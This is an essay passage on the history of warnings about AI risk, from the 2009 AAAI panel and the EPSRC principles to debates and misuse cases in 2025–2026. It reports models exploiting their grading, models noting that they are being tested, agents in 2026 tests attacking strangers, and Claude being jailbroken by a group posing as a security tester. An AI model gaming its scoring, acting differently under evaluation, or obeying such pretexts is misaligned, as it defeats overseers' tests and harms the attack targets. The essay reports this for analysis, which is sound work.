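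The ten-year limit had a bigger effect on which questions roboticists considered long-term. Veruggio reported that an anthropologist had divided the robotics community into people with no interest in ethics, people with short-term concerns and people with long-term ones. The examples of long-term concerns were the gaps between rich and poor countries and between young and old, and did not include loss of control.

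Four years later, two British research councils held a retreat on robotics for experts in technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. One of the councils was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose name the resulting principles usually carry. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprinted the five rules, which amount to the following:

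1. Nobody should design robots mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People, not robots, are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with the law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

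The group rejected Asimov's laws because Asimov had addressed them to the robots, when only people can be subject to a law. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) explains that this mattered so much to the group because all the academics at the retreat had seen how eagerly people identify with machines. They thought companies and governments could exploit the confusion by making robots appear responsible for decisions people had made.

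That worry was shrewd, and the second rule still works well for assigning blame. When AI agents attacked strangers in 2026, the organisations running the tests investigated and published what went wrong, and nobody suggested suing the agents. But the rule doesn't help much with control, because knowing whom to blame does not stop a machine. Boden and colleagues wrote that people can make sure robots' actions are designed to obey human laws. In 2010 this reasonably described machines that engineers programmed by hand, but engineers who train a large neural network cannot promise the same.

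### The best case for waiting

These limits were useful because they kept people to questions they could answer. Someone who writes rules for a machine that doesn't exist has to guess how it will work. If the guess is wrong, the rules may be useless, or they may restrict the wrong things and be hard to remove.

The British principles show how quickly early rules can become fixed, even though their drafters called them a "living document". In April 2016 the British AI society, AISB, held a workshop to reassess them. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, reported a heated debate about whether a robot could be more than a tool, and a unanimous vote to amend the principles through a thorough and inclusive process. Also in 2016, the British Standards Institution built the existing version into its guide to the ethical design of robots.

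Delaying AI can also harm people. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz wrote that hospitals' slow adoption of existing AI methods was causing unnecessary deaths. He worried that anxiety about losing control of AI, which some considered premature, might slow or stop valuable research.

Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel, gave the argument its best-known form in 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng agreed that the problem might come up one day but saw no way to work on it productively yet. In *Human Compatible*, Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

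Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, made the opposite case by comparing research to home insurance. People insure their homes although a fire is unlikely, and a non-negligible chance of human-level AI would similarly justify a modest amount of research. They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, given the record of such predictions. For example, in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

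The two sides were partly arguing about different quantities. Let p be the chance that dangerous machines arrive, q the chance that research done now will prevent the harm when they do, V the size of the loss, and c the cost of the research. The research is worth doing if

p × q × V > c

Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of harm was not negligible. Ng's remark is mostly about the chance that early precautions would help if the danger arose. That chance is close to 1 for home insurance, because the policy pays out however the fire starts, but it can be very low for early safety research. Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, did not carry over to neural networks.

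But even a low q may be enough. Suppose p is 10%, q is one in a thousand, and the loss is one year of world output, about $100 trillion. The research would then be worth up to $10 billion. These figures are invented, and a similar calculation could justify work on almost any remote disaster, so it should not settle the matter. It does show that the case for waiting is much stronger for binding rules, which can deprive everyone of a technology's benefits, than for research, which in 2009 would have cost some salaries.

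### What the panel's members did next

The members of the AAAI panel soon had new evidence. In slides from 2015, Selman wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds in five years. The main reason was that machines were beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply the perception. When Stanley won its desert race in 2005, it was driving "blind", in Selman's word. Once perception worked, those older methods became more useful.

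Selman also reported that researchers still did not agree on what to do. He thought they could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that the technologies behind them, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict because they had so many other uses. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems, including separate AI programs to monitor a running system. The researchers who had waited for the technology to become clearer now found it harder to restrict, because companies were investing in it on an unprecedented scale.

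Horvitz responded by founding a study meant to outlast any one panel. In 2014 Stanford agreed to host it as the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which was to produce a report every five years. Loss of control was one of 18 suggested topics. His memo is more open-minded than the 2009 report because he asked whether loss of control was possible, how it might happen and what people could do beforehand. He still expected delays in using AI to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

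The study's first report came out in 2016, from a group chaired by Peter Stone, who had also been on the AAAI panel. The group found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and added that nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to in the near future. This was accurate for 2016, but the report was about life in 2030, and "imminent" covers only part of the years until then.

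Members' views later diverged. David McAllester remained the most concerned about the long term. In a 2014 blog post, he wrote that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, it was prudent to think about making it safe, and he suggested giving each machine the mission of serving one person within the law. Thomas Dietterich took a middle position. As AAAI president, he signed the 2015 open letter that accompanied the research priorities of Russell and his co-authors. That year he and Horvitz also published a list of AI risks that was mostly about software bugs, cyberattacks and machines that follow instructions too literally. Ten years later, he and Rodney Brooks were on a panel about how perceptions of AI differ from reality (AIhub, 2026).

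In a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni argued that it was too early to act and proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars and programs that formulate learning problems for themselves. He thought that after one appeared, people would still have ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

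Waiting for Etzioni's signs is better than an open-ended delay because the signs define when the wait ends, but nobody has to act when they appear. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and AI agents set up and run their own machine-learning experiments, so some of his signs have at least partly arrived. Etzioni's claim that there would be ample time was also a forecast, and he had no better evidence for it than others had for the dates they predicted.

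### The statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 many researchers, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At least six of the AAAI panel's 25 members signed it: Horvitz, Selman, McAllester, Sheila McIlraith, Michael Wellman and Alan Mackworth. Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Ronald Arkin also signed, as did Tony Prescott, who had chaired the workshop on the British principles.

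Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel, both signed the 2023 statement. In 2009 they had relayed a recommendation to tell the public how unlikely radical outcomes were. They could have signed without changing their estimate, since a person can think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on it. The statement is also only one sentence long, less than half the length of its preamble, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and a text that short attracts people who would disagree about any number or policy. Still, advising people to treat the danger like nuclear war is very different from advising them to reassure the public.

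Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, answered the old objection in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said it was "not too early" to set up guardrails and institutions, and gave the example of pandemics, which few people had thought about before COVID-19. Ng was not persuaded, and wrote that AI would be a key part of the solution to threats such as pandemics and climate change, so people who wanted humanity to survive should make it go faster.

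### AAAI in 2025

In its March 2025 report on the future of AI research, produced under outgoing president Francesca Rossi, AAAI treated human-level AI as an ordinary research topic, with a chapter on artificial general intelligence and another on ethics and safety. The first in a series of public video discussions was about the development of artificial general intelligence, with Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos, a signatory of the 2023 statement, as speakers.

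Unlike the 2009 panel, the 2025 panel also surveyed other researchers. Of the respondents, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. But 70% opposed halting research on general intelligence until full safety and control mechanisms existed, and 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

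Most respondents therefore took the risks seriously enough to want safeguards, but did not want to halt research. Opinion had changed since 2009, but the practical difference was smaller because both groups would have let research continue at its existing pace. The belief that current methods would not produce human-level AI also made it easier to oppose a halt.

### Preparation in late 2026

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on that year's Hinton Lectures, he was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group won the 2012 image-recognition contest, said at the same event that superintelligence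 was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

Christiano's date is a personal judgement, and earlier forecasts in this field give little reason to trust anyone's date. His account of the mechanism is better supported, because testers have repeatedly found models exploiting the way they are scored.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

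An agreement of this kind needs a way to measure ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models learn to exploit their scoring.

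The proposal also depends on knowing which safeguards are adequate. Testers can't yet be sure of that, partly because statements that the model is being tested appear more often in the output of newer models. So in late 2026 the leading companies were discussing limits in public but had not agreed on what to measure or how to show that a model was safe.

### What an earlier start could have done

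Nobody in 1972 or 2009 could have worked out how to train today's models safely, because nobody knew what those models would be. Researchers could have worked on safeguards that don't depend on how a machine thinks. Russell and colleagues gave the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose designers checked it mathematically against a formal description of what it should do. Software like this can help confine any kind of program. But it would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because people had left the agents in those tests connected to the internet, in some cases by mistake.

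Better procedures might have prevented some of them. Veruggio's recommendations on recorders and limits to autonomy needed no scientific breakthrough, and engineers could have spent twenty years testing which versions worked. The field could also have trained more people. A student who began a doctorate on the control of AI systems in 2009 would have finished around when Selman noticed the change in mood, when hardly anyone had such training.

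International agreement is the hardest case. The Serbelloni group foresaw ruthless competition between countries, but in 1972 no government would have negotiated over machines that could barely stack blocks. Starting early doesn't guarantee success. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and still have no treaty in force. If the limits Altman and Brockman proposed took as long to negotiate, companies would still have no agreement in 2038, nine years after the end of the period Christiano warned about.

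## Warnings about crime, privacy and work

The members of the 2009 AAAI panel doubted that people would lose control of machines on a large scale, but they did want researchers to start on some nearer problems. Horvitz and Selman described several of these in the interim report, and members gave more examples to The New York Times that July. Apart from weapons, the main warnings were:

- Criminals or hostile governments might use malicious software that learns and reasons.
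- They might also use AI to study particular people over a long time and then act against them in secret.
- A criminal might use synthetic speech that passes for a human being.
- Machines might appear to care about people while feeling nothing.
- It might be unclear who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw.
- AI might destroy a widening range of jobs.

Horvitz and Selman wrote of malicious uses: "To our knowledge, such efforts have not yet occurred." They gave no dates, probabilities or estimates of size for any of these harms, so the warnings are much easier to confirm than to refute.

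### A flirting program in 2007

The claim that nobody had yet misused AI may already have been out of date. In December 2007 an Australian security firm, PC Tools, warned about CyberLover, a program that a Russian website was advertising for use in chat rooms. Reuters' *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007) quotes the site's boasts that the program could flirt with ten women at once, get their phone numbers and never be found out. Users could also set it to persuade people to visit a website or pay for mobile phone credit. *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* (Fried, 2007) reports that it compiled a file on everyone it chatted with, including their name, contact details and photographs.

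This is a weak counterexample, because PC Tools sold protection against such programs and had no exact figures on how many people used this one. The seller denied that the program was for identity fraud and said it collected only what people volunteered. Still, someone was trying to sell a program for automated conversation and covert profiling fourteen months before the panel met at Asilomar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a modern equivalent, a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. The swindlers manually used ChatGPT to write some messages and left others to an automated chatbot.

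### Malicious software

The closest match to the panel's warning about software is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malicious programs, and rewrite and rebuild any that were detected until the products no longer detected them. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied their conversations, suppressing read receipts so that the owners would not notice.

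Horvitz and Selman had imagined viruses and worms that could learn. In this case, a commercial AI service did the reasoning, and the programs it produced were fairly conventional. That gives defenders one advantage, because the company running the service can see what its customers are doing and close their accounts. It can't do this to criminals who download a model and run it on their own computers.

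AI also lets attackers work faster. One criminal group in Anthropic's study collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to help by posing as a security firm testing defences. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in its summary, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of an operation against about 30 targets. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

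It is harder to say how common such attacks are. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking over a year and found that 67.3% had used AI to make offensive tools such as malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure does not measure what share of all hacking involves AI. Anthropic also chose the cases in its September study because they were notable, so they may not be typical. Nobody has a good estimate of how many attacks would not have happened without AI.

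### Profiling and propaganda

The panel's warning about profiling was its most accurate. Horvitz and Selman had warned of "relatively deep and long-term learning and reasoning about individuals", followed by harmful actions against them. In one case Anthropic describes, someone working in line with the Chinese government's aims copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude helped pick out those who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude also wrote the messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated their replies. It refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation.

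Surveillance of this kind used to need a large staff. Anthropic found that a Chinese unit monitoring religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

Horvitz added propaganda to the warnings in 2014, when he asked what would happen to democracy if people could train systems to change how others vote without the voters noticing. Neither the interim report nor the newspaper interviews had mentioned it. Such campaigns are now cheap to run, but there is little evidence that they work. An Istanbul company used Claude to build a system for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about a thousand fake accounts and material aimed at each of the country's 222 constituencies. Anthropic, Claude's developer, found no sign that the system's output had spread into genuine communities.

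OpenAI shut down two more campaigns in October 2026. An Iranian network had used seven invented Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Russian operatives had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, but Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that local employees seem to have written much of its published research themselves, in good faith. The operatives therefore relied more on unwitting people than on AI for that part of the deception.

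### Synthetic voices

Programs can now copy a voice from a short recording, and criminals use them to phone people and pose as a relative in trouble. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses from such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, about one dollar in every 4,000 that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025.

AI of all kinds played a part in 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion total. Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Swindlers use chatbots to hold thousands of conversations at once and fake videos of celebrities to recommend the schemes. The panel's members were right about synthetic voices, but written conversation, which CyberLover had already attempted, is probably more profitable.

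These figures could be too high or too low. Victims often can't tell whether a voice or message came from a machine, and many people never report fraud. The FBI noted that all investment fraud cost more than $8 billion, and concluded that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap between that total and the losses attributed to AI would also exist if most swindlers didn't use AI.

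### Machines that seem to care

Horvitz had built a machine of the kind that worried the panel. It asked patients about their symptoms, and when a mother said her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A physician told Horvitz that expressing sympathy this way was a great idea, because he had no time to do it himself. The panel asked what would follow if machines expressed feelings they did not have, and recommended bringing in psychologists and ethicists to find out.

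By 2025 AI companions were a mass product. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 teenagers that spring and found that 72% had tried one. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with their friends. In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it in a given week.

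Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for harm from chatbot use in a four-week experiment with 981 people. By the end, those who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The evidence for dependence is therefore good, but there is weaker evidence that chatbots cause it in people who would otherwise have been fine.

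### Liability

The panel's third group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous or partly autonomous system causes harm in a way nobody foresaw. Courts have begun to decide this case by case. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a woman while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. The jury held the driver responsible for the other 67% and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

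Another question is whether a chatbot's output is a product or speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for the purposes of the lawsuit. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

The European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. A separate directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, as they are for defective physical goods, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. The panel was right that liability would be a problem, though one could say the same of nearly any new technology.

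### Jobs

The panel gave self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots as examples of threats to employment. Household robots have hardly displaced anyone. The strongest evidence of displacement so far is about young people in office jobs.

In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations that AI could greatly affect, such as programming and customer service, with occupations it could affect less. Since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the others. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The pattern also held within individual firms, which makes it less likely that a few struggling companies explain it.

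The cause is still disputed. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so they might have taken on fewer beginners anyway. Two months after the Stanford study, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

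Both findings can be true, since workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. But both studies use data from before the coding agents of 2026, and if job losses spread to more occupations, national figures would show it only after some delay. The panel may have been right about this warning, but nobody has yet established that it was.

### Why these warnings were easier to get right

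Nearly everything on the panel's list was a cheaper or better version of something people already did. Swindlers had long posed as relatives and lovers, spies had kept files, and employers had replaced workers with machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the criminals and propagandists the company caught were mostly adding AI to their existing methods.

The motives were also familiar, since readers already understand why a thief wants money. Anyone who warns about loss of control has to explain why a machine would act against people, and the answer depends on how engineers will build it.

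The warnings did not depend on a date for human-level AI either. Fraud with a cloned voice does not require human-level AI, because the voice only has to fool one grandparent for a few minutes. The panel's members could therefore agree about the risk of fraud even though their estimates of when human-level machines would arrive differed by centuries.

The interim report lists plausible harms but omits others that were no harder to foresee, including propaganda and discrimination by programs that learn from biased records. Such discrimination became one of the main complaints about AI in the following decade.

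### Whether distant risks crowd out nearer ones

The panel's long-term group wanted to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* made the point more strongly in an editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

Hardly anyone in the field was working on loss of control in 2009, so if distant risks had been the obstacle, the panel's own recommendations should have done well. The panel wanted researchers to redouble their work on AI methods that protect people's data. Some useful methods did spread. Differential privacy adds carefully measured noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, and the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. Federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016, trains a shared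 model on people's phones without collecting their raw data. But differential privacy dates from 2006, Google had its own commercial reasons, and there is no sign that the panel influenced either method. In 2014 Horvitz was still asking how to protect people from unwanted inferences about their health, beliefs and weaknesses. Anthropic's cases suggest that profiling has advanced faster than privacy protection.

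The panel also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. DARPA funded a programme on this from 2017 to 2021, mainly so that soldiers would know when to trust a machine's advice, though again a link to the panel is hard to trace. Explanation has since become important for studying the risk the panel played down, because evaluators now read models' written reasoning to find out why the models attacked real systems. In this area, work on the nearer and more distant problems is largely the same.

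The best direct test of the distraction argument is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, participants were more concerned about these present harms than about catastrophe.

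The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the result as support for a general rule, which goes further than the evidence. The experiments measured only what people said just after reading a few headlines, and worry is not scarce in the way that money and legislative time are. A foundation that funds research on loss of control can't spend the same grant on fraud, for example. Nobody seems to have measured whether attention to one AI risk shifts budgets or laws away from others.

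California is at least one case where they did not. In autumn 2025 its governor signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Two weeks later he signed another, which requires the makers of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a program when they might mistake it for a person, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide.
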